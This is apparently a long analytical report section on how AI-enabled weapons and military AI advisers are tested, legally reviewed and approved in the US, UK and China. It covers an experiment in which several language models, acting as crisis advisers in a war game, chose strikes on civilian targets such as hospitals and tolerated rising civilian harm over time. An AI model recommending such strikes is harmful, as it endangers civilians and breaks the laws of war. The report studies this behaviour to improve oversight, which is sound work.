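### What official guidance requires

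The American manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers retrain a model, and how the system's changes relate to earlier tests. Programme managers must write down what would trigger new tests. The manual comes from the operational test office, which faces the proposed budget cut.

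The manual leaves each programme's testers to define how much testing is enough. This is defensible, because 3,000 trials would be excessive for software that predicts engine failures and too few for many weapons. But a programme short of time could choose a low number. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of the Pentagon's software-buying rules, rates a rule as only partly covering a risk if it lacks the specific standards or triggers needed to manage that risk in a repeatable way. A rule that tells each programme to write its own trigger for retesting would probably get this partial rating. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has since ordered standard test methods.

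The British Ministry of Defence's directive also relies on judgement. It requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, and the officials responsible for the risk must judge the evidence throughout the system's life. Users must take part in testing, including after the system is retrained. Projects that cannot comply with part of the directive may adapt the requirements, but must assess and manage the added risk.

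The Military Aviation Authority goes further on performance, though its notice covers software that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, not target selection. It says engineers should set clear performance targets for the AI and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces older software or human decisions, engineers must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, and may then try to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall. The American risk matrix does not compare a weapon with what it replaces. The authority also considers testing in all foreseeable conditions infeasible, and no substitute for sound development.

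The American guidance is less suited to software that gives advice. The 2025 guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. The manual, as issued, excludes generative AI, which produces new text, images or plans, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The department intends to add both when test procedures mature. A language model that proposes targets to an officer therefore falls outside both documents, although the same office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more generally. The British directive covers language models and planning aids, and includes a warning that believable but wrong outputs may mislead operators.

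### A test of language models as advisers

Testing an adviser is difficult because most military decisions have no single right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) avoided this problem by counting choices that the law of war clearly forbids or treats with suspicion. The experiment adapted earlier war games between language models to measure targeting instead of escalation.

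Each simulation placed six unnamed countries in an aerial crisis lasting fourteen turns. One language model played all six. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of thirty, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five military targets, five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five "dual-use" targets, such as power stations and railway stations, that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 thirty times each, with ten runs set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

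Two of the measures concern the law. One counts strikes on purely civilian targets, which appear to break the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. The other counts dual-use strikes, which may be lawful but require an attacker to weigh the civilian harm. Two more measures estimate how much harm a model will tolerate, on average and at worst. They use an assumed number of civilian deaths for each civilian or dual-use target, averaged from three real attacks. These numbers range from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city.

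| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average assumed deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA all chose civilian targets in some runs, and all tolerated more harm late in the crisis than at the start. This rise is a good reason to test AI advisers over a long exchange, because a single question would not reveal it. The choice of model affected civilian strikes more than the region did. LLaMA was significantly more likely than the other two to choose a civilian target at least once in a run, and it tolerated significantly more harm than GPT-4o, both on average and at worst. The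 number of civilian strikes per simulation differed significantly only between LLaMA and Gemini.

The share of simulations with a civilian strike is higher than the share of decisions that choose one, because each simulation includes many decisions. Six countries could each make up to three choices on each of fourteen turns, for a maximum of 252 per run. If they used them all, LLaMA chose a civilian target about 1.4 percent of the time and Gemini about 0.4 percent. Even the lower rate would be alarming in an adviser that staff consult hundreds of times a day. Thirty runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. If a model chose no civilian targets in any of them, testers could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only that it would do so in more than about 9.5 percent of runs.

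The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. The simulation included no random events or uncertain information, and its assumed death tolls didn't account for warnings, time of day or population density. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether officers given the same list would have done better. Newer models have overtaken all three that were tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what an army would buy today. The method is more useful than the scores, because a defence ministry could run it on any model it is considering, using its own rules of engagement and comparing the results with its own officers' choices.

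### Generative AI inside the weapon

*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025), written for an expert commission set up by the Dutch government, covers the possible uses of generative AI within weapons themselves, the likelihood of adoption, the risks, and the options for dealing with them.

Boulanin expects generative models to help mainly with perception, communication with people, and adaptation to surprises. For the example munition, a model could produce artificial pictures of lorries at dusk to fill the gap in the training data. It could turn a spoken order into a flight plan, or make a new plan when smoke covers the road. It might recognise that the people beside a vehicle are trying to surrender.

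Each benefit brings an accident risk. Errors in artificial pictures could make the classifier worse. The munition might misinterpret the order or plan a route across a border. It might also fail to recognise a surrender because its training data came from another culture. Boulanin adds the risk of hostile interference, which is harder to rule out when a model was trained on the open internet, and of wider effects on warfare, such as faster fighting and weaker human control. Few of these dangers are new, but generative AI makes them worse because its makers often can't explain its behaviour and have no robust way to measure its reliability.

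Boulanin judged in April 2025 that current models were not reliable enough for critical weapon software, and expected cautious armed forces to start with support tasks. Training data was another obstacle, since the people who label secret military images may need security clearance and military expertise. But rivalry, war or commercial pressure could lead some states to field immature systems anyway. The Soviet Union deployed satellites that it knew often failed, and Ukraine has relaxed certification during the war to field new systems quickly. This part of the assessment estimates how likely states are to adopt the technology but gives no probability of harm once they have, so an official could not use it to place a weapon in the risk matrix.

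Boulanin considers whether to accept the risk, avoid it or reduce it. Accepting it is not viable given the technology's known limits. Avoiding it would be reasonable until someone develops proper ways to measure reliability, but Boulanin expects the major powers to reject a pause, partly because they would not trust each other to keep to it. The remaining option is to reduce the risk by defining the system's use clearly, testing it thoroughly for that use, limiting its targets, area and duration of operation, and validating it through a repeatable process after every significant update.

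The case against avoiding the risk is political, and it applies more to a joint pause than to a single weapon, because one state can still decide to leave generative AI out of its own munition. The case for reducing the risk depends on tests that Boulanin considers immature, although limits on area and duration help even without a known error rate because they cap the damage a faulty munition can do. A claim that retraining has made the model safe enough needs test evidence that is still missing.

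### What simulation and monitoring can replace

Simulation seems to avoid the need for the 410 years of live trials. A computer could run 3 million virtual attacks in days if the autonomy software can run faster than real time, though some can't. Simulation can replace live trials for much of the search for faults, for situations too dangerous to stage, and for rerunning old scenarios after an update.

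Simulation can't replace evidence that the virtual world behaves like the real one. Three million virtual attacks without a mistake put the error rate below one in a million inside the simulator. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that its designers left out a feature of real roads that causes one mistake in 1,000 attacks. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the expected error rate, ten times the limit the simulation appeared to establish. More virtual attacks would not reduce this risk. Live trials might, if testers use them to compare the simulator's predictions with what happens on the range. The Department of Defense calls the mismatch between simulation and reality a "reality gap", and advises programmes to treat simulation as a complement to live testing.

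Monitoring after fielding uses data from the actual war and can show that conditions have changed before anyone is hurt. For example, if the share of pictures taken in low sun rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, engineers can warn commanders without waiting for a mistake. Under the American manual, testers support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and a return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The Military Aviation Authority wants continued monitoring for evidence that a system is less safe than its designers argued.

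But monitoring cannot replace testing before fielding, because it detects errors only after they have happened. If *p* is the munition's error rate per attack, an army must make about 3/*p* attacks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. It should expect about three mistakes in that many attacks, whatever the value of *p*. If winter has raised the error rate to 0.01, the army would need about 300 attacks and should expect to hit about three lorries by mistake.

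The army also has to notice when the munition hits the wrong target. This is difficult because the munition destroys its own camera when it strikes, jamming may block its last pictures, and wrecks behind enemy lines are hard to inspect. If the army records a burnt lorry as a tank, it counts an error as a success, and engineers may use the mislabelled picture to train the next version.

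## Legal review and approval before fielding

Test results also go to lawyers, who must decide whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. In the United States, some autonomous weapons then need approval from senior officials, who judge them against the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare". At each of these stages, a state that has joined the protocol must determine whether the protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

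More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates the US policy of reviewing weapons to 1974, which makes it older than the treaty.

Few parties are publicly known to have a review procedure. Researchers counting the states that have one have usually found about twenty or fewer. Others may review their weapons in secret, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish its conclusions or even reveal that a review took place, and no outside body can overrule the result.

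A reviewer usually begins with treaties that ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes suffering that serves no military purpose, whether troops can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The answers depend on the weapon's normal, expected use, so a rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

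A soldier with a rifle judges whether the person in the sights is a lawful target, but people make part of that judgment in advance when the weapon is autonomous. The reviewer therefore also has to consider whether a commander could still obey the law given what the weapon does after launch.

### The example munition under review

No treaty specifically bans the example munition, and its warhead is an ordinary explosive. The difficult question is whether troops can direct it at military targets. Suppose its classifier flags nearly every armoured vehicle and 0.1 percent of lorries. On a motorway with 1,000 lorries for every armoured vehicle, about half of the vehicles it flags are lorries. The same munition could be fairly precise on an evacuated front line, where there are few lorries. The law sets no limit on the error rate, so the reviewer has to use judgment.

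Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", the reviewer can give a conditional answer. A sensible approval might permit launches only in daylight, over areas where recent surveillance has shown few civilian vehicles. These conditions help only if the people who plan missions know about them. The reviewer could also recommend building some of them into the software, so that it blocks launches near dusk.

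Conditions can also change between launch and strike. A commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and does so at launch, perhaps using a picture of an empty road. If a bus stops beside a tank thirty-five minutes later, the munition will still dive, because it scores vehicles but does not count the people near them. The law requires attackers to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator watching the video could cancel it, but not if jamming has cut the link. The reviewer could require the munition to abandon its attack whenever the link fails, which would protect the bus but make the weapon nearly useless under the heavy jamming it was designed for.

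### When an update needs a new review

Suppose engineers later retrain the classifier so that the munition also attacks pickup trucks carrying machine guns, but leave the airframe, warhead and radio unchanged. Article 36 covers a "new" weapon without specifying whether new software makes an old weapon new. A fresh review seems clearly due here, because civilians also drive pickups, which the original reviewer never considered. American policy removes some of the doubt by requiring legal review both when a programme buys an autonomous weapon and when it modifies one.

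It is harder to decide whether an update meant only to improve the recognition of tanks at dusk needs a new review. The intended targets have not changed, so a lawyer might reasonably conclude that the old review still holds. But the lawyer can't tell from a description of the update whether retraining has made the classifier worse at something else, and has to wait for test results.

The reviewer could approve a list of targets, a set of conditions and a maximum error rate, and engineers would return for another review only when an update might breach one of them. Lawyers would not have to review most routine updates, but testers would struggle to enforce the error limit because they could not run enough trials between weekly updates to show that the munition still met it.

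### Proposals for faster reviews

Wood and Hamilton start from the problem that testing a retrained model can take longer than its supplier needs to build the next one. If the review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, the army falls behind the technology, and engineers must rework every version built on any defect the reviewers find.

Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. Firms would decide when to consult the advisers, who would have no oversight power. An adviser might warn the munition's engineers in the first month that pickup trucks would raise a legal problem, before anyone had collected 10,000 pictures of them. Wood and Hamilton call this a concrete step but "no silver bullet", since early advice does not shorten the trials that a learned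 model needs.

The Trump administration has put more emphasis on removing requirements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In November, the Pentagon issued guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance aims to reform lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. If an enemy's drones change every few weeks, soldiers may die while a better defence awaits approval.

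One objection to involving legal advisers in design is that they may lose their independence. An adviser who has spent two years helping to design a munition may find it hard to conclude that the army shouldn't have it, and a firm that dislikes the advice can stop asking for it. Having different people conduct the final review would help with the first problem but do less about the second, because firms may be less candid with an adviser whose notes go to the reviewer.

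### Which American weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, establishes the senior review. A programme must first determine whether the directive applies. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems that are not weapon systems. Separate software that recommends targets to an officer therefore probably falls outside the directive, however many strikes follow from its recommendations.

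The programme must then decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review if it has no autonomous mode. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a type of tank does not, so the army can't avoid review by arguing that the example munition's operator "selected" armoured vehicles in general. It would have a better case if crews always drew a tiny search area around a tank they had already seen. The directive treats some homing missiles as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen target will be in the missile's view.

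Some autonomous weapons are also exempt:

- Weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only objects as targets, not people.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two restrictions.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

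A ship's automatic gun would normally qualify for the first exemption. The example munition needs senior review because it searches for targets instead of defending anything.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before fielding. The table summarises what these officials have to verify.

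| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations confirm this with the actual controls, training and procedures |
| Time and area of attack | The weapon will keep to the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
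| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and understandable controls |
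| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The list covers most of what an assessor would want to know about the munition, including its effect on lorry drivers, but it gives the three officials no minimum standard for the answers. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

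An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Adding pickup trucks as targets would probably require a new review, but improving recognition at dusk might not. The armed service concerned first judges whether a review is needed, and may ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

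The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause covers only the senior approvals and the list of things to verify, so a waiver should not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive does not limit how long a waiver may last. A measure summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reasons and expected duration.

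Outsiders can't tell how often officials have used the senior review or its waivers, or whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The department may have good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but it could publish a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers while revealing very little to an enemy.

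### The June 2026 memorandum

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update must support the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify which criteria, exemptions or waivers should change. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review as the current one, and the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a replacement by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publicising it.

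Defence and intelligence officials also had 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. White House officials review both documents before publication, and the test methods may be classified. It is unclear whether either document was finished on time, and the lack of a published version would not show that it was late.

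The strategy may protect civilians less than its name suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, and it must set baseline security practices. A munition could be safe from hackers and always ready to launch but still mistake lorries for tanks. The test methods are more promising. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones. If testers attach numbers to these definitions, senior officials will have a more precise standard than "acceptable levels".

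The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. Officials had 90 days to write a replacement policy for national security systems.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution, partly because it requires rigorous testing. This view has some merit, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had put speed first. But the memorandum calls for faster adoption just as firmly, and it adds no new approval requirement for weapons. Its effect on weapons will depend mostly on the revised directive.

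### The Senate's draft rules

The existing senior review is set out in a directive, which a secretary of defense can rewrite. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the review into law, so that only Congress could change it. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also spell out the requirement for human judgment, which has lacked a clear definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

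Such records would help engineers discover that a burnt wreck listed as a tank had been a lorry, if the munition transmitted them before it exploded. Jamming makes intervention harder to guarantee, so officials would have to decide whether the example munition's timer was an adequate substitute. The draft supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed a version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in its procurement and research titles refers to the wider rules on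 human judgment and senior review, though Congress could put them in another title. The rules were not yet law at that point.

### A supplier's limits

During contract negotiations in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which, as Klare reports, essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute was in federal court by September.

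Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that receive approval, so American review does not impose the limit on weapons that Anthropic wanted. The company knew its model's weaknesses better than most customers could. But it was not accountable to voters, and an army can't easily plan operations around software that a supplier might withdraw.

NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modifications is a useful safeguard, because a supplier that quietly retrained a model could invalidate the tests and the legal review. However, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. If the supplier discovered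 a dangerous fault during a war, it would have to persuade officials to act.

### British and Chinese practice

Britain is bound by Article 36, and its military lawyers review new weapons. Its defence ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, covers more than the American Directive 3000.09 does. A British program that recommends targets would have to meet JSP 936's requirements, whereas an American one would probably not need the senior review under Directive 3000.09. But JSP 936 gives projects some freedom to adapt its requirements. Directive 3000.09 requires the signatures of three named officials, or a waiver from a fourth, which makes it easier to establish later who approved a particular weapon.

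China is also bound by Article 36. It has told the United Nations that states should ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law, but it has not published a review procedure nearly as detailed as the American or British documents. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described such weapons as unacceptable if they combine several traits, including full autonomy and the absence of any way to stop them once launched. The example munition has a radio link and a timer, so it would probably not meet that description. Foreign governments have to rely on intelligence or guesswork to judge how strictly Chinese officials review a munition.

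### Lawful, approved and destabilising

Suppose a state buys 5,000 of the example munitions and retrains them to find mobile radar vehicles. The vehicles are military targets, they look nothing like lorries, and trials in every season go well. The lawyers and the senior officials approve the weapon.

The neighbouring state uses the same radars to watch for missiles aimed at its nuclear forces. It now has to consider that it could lose most of these radars in forty minutes, and that the swarm might be the start of a nuclear attack. Its generals may respond by dispersing their missiles or planning to fire them sooner, so the new munition makes war more dangerous even if it never hits a wrong target.

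Neither an Article 36 review nor the list in Directive 3000.09 requires anyone to consider whether a weapon will frighten a neighbouring state, or what that state might do in response. A lawyer examines whether an attack would break the law, and the neighbour's fear does not make an attack on a radar unlawful. The American officials who approve weapons under the directive are better placed to raise the problem, since the under secretary for policy is one of the three who must approve, and military strategists sit on the working group that supports them. They could refuse approval because of what the neighbour might do. But they review one type of weapon at a time, and the neighbour's fear depends partly on how many the state buys.

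## Errors that people and machines make together

A legal reviewer or a senior official may approve a weapon on the assumption that its operator will catch its mistakes. Someone then has to measure how often the operator misses them, because the operator is part of the weapon's safety system. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

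### The failure rate of a human check

If a fraction *e* of a decision-support system's proposed targets are lorries, and the reviewing officer rejects a fraction *c* of these bad proposals, the share of proposals that end in a strike on a lorry is *e*(1−*c*). If *e* is 0.001 and the officer catches nine bad proposals in ten, that share is 0.0001. An assessor also needs to know how often the officer rejects good proposals, because an officer who rejected every proposal would prevent all strikes on lorries but also all strikes on valid targets.

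Measuring *c* is hard because mistakes are rare. Testers would need about 100,000 proposals to collect 100 bad ones, and their estimate of *c* could still be off by ten percentage points. They could plant false targets instead, but an officer who sees one every few minutes will probably check more carefully than one who hasn't seen a mistake for a week.

More accurate software can also make the officer worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people follow bad advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers halve *e* to 0.0005, but the officer relaxes and catches only seven bad proposals in ten. The rate of strikes on lorries then rises from 0.0001 to 0.00015.

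The formula also needs a value of *c* for the mistakes this software makes. A lorry that the classifier mistakes for a tank in low sun may look like one to the officer too, especially if the officer is working from the same blurred picture. An officer who is good at spotting lorries in general may therefore miss most of the ones the classifier has labelled as tanks.

### Why people miss mistakes

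Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, causes two kinds of error. An officer may act on wrong advice, such as a proposal to strike a lorry, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

Lack of time makes both worse. Twenty officers working twelve hours on 1,000 proposals would have about fourteen minutes for each, if they worked separately and took no breaks. That may be enough time to look at a picture, but not to find out who has used a building since the last survey. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and attribute the controversy to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, longer reviews might have changed little.

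People also lose skills they rarely use. An officer who has spent years approving targets proposed by software may struggle to find a target, or rule one out, without it.

Displays can hide uncertainty in the software's output. If the threshold for flagging a vehicle is a confidence score of 0.70, the screen may show the same red box for 0.71 as for 0.99. Similarly, a map symbol may not show that its information is ten years old.

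### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The batteries were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), describes how the software classified objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types found worldwide, and the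 descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the query got no answer. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. They had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted query was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit may have shown no warning.

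The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds, perhaps because it measured a different interval. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

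The human check failed even though the crew did what the army had taught them. US Central Command concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules, but listed those rules, the training and the firing doctrine among the contributory factors.

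On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the published summary of the inquiry does not explain why the batteries misidentified it. Three groups of people had a chance to stop the launch, but their judgments were not independent, because both batteries used the same kind of system and the command centre acted on their reports.

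Several of the faults were already known. Hawley found that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. The army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted friend-or-foe query had also performed badly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support for a lasting fix.

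According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". The briefing attributes this loss to the choice of training, so automation may have been only part of the cause.

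Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. But American batteries fired at only eleven objects, and two of them (18 percent) were friendly. In the example bands of the American safety standard, the rate per sortie is "remote" and the rate per engagement is "frequent". Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Its largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

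The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that did not work by itself. Hawley reports that in a later trial of new Patriot software and command arrangements, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the crews lacked adequate training.

### Experiments on automation bias

The inquiries describe two disasters in detail but cannot show how often people follow bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

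Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most of these rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

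Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice than either none or a lot. However, few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

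People who did badly in the practice rounds also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so switching alone does not show automation bias. The experiment also differed greatly from work in a command post. No lives depended on the answers, the participants were civilians, and the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. Militaries would soon stop using a targeting tool that inaccurate, and officers would behave differently with one that was nearly always right.

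Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. An assessor needs the rate when the advice was wrong, as it was in about half of these trials. After adjusting for differences between the groups, that rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

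Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This is encouraging for armies that intend to give operators honest test results.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, which it calls algorithm aversion. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

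West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also did not test whether people miss dangers when the machine gives no warning, or how cadets would perform at the end of a long shift.

### AI targeting in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days.

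Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

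On that first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried press reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault.

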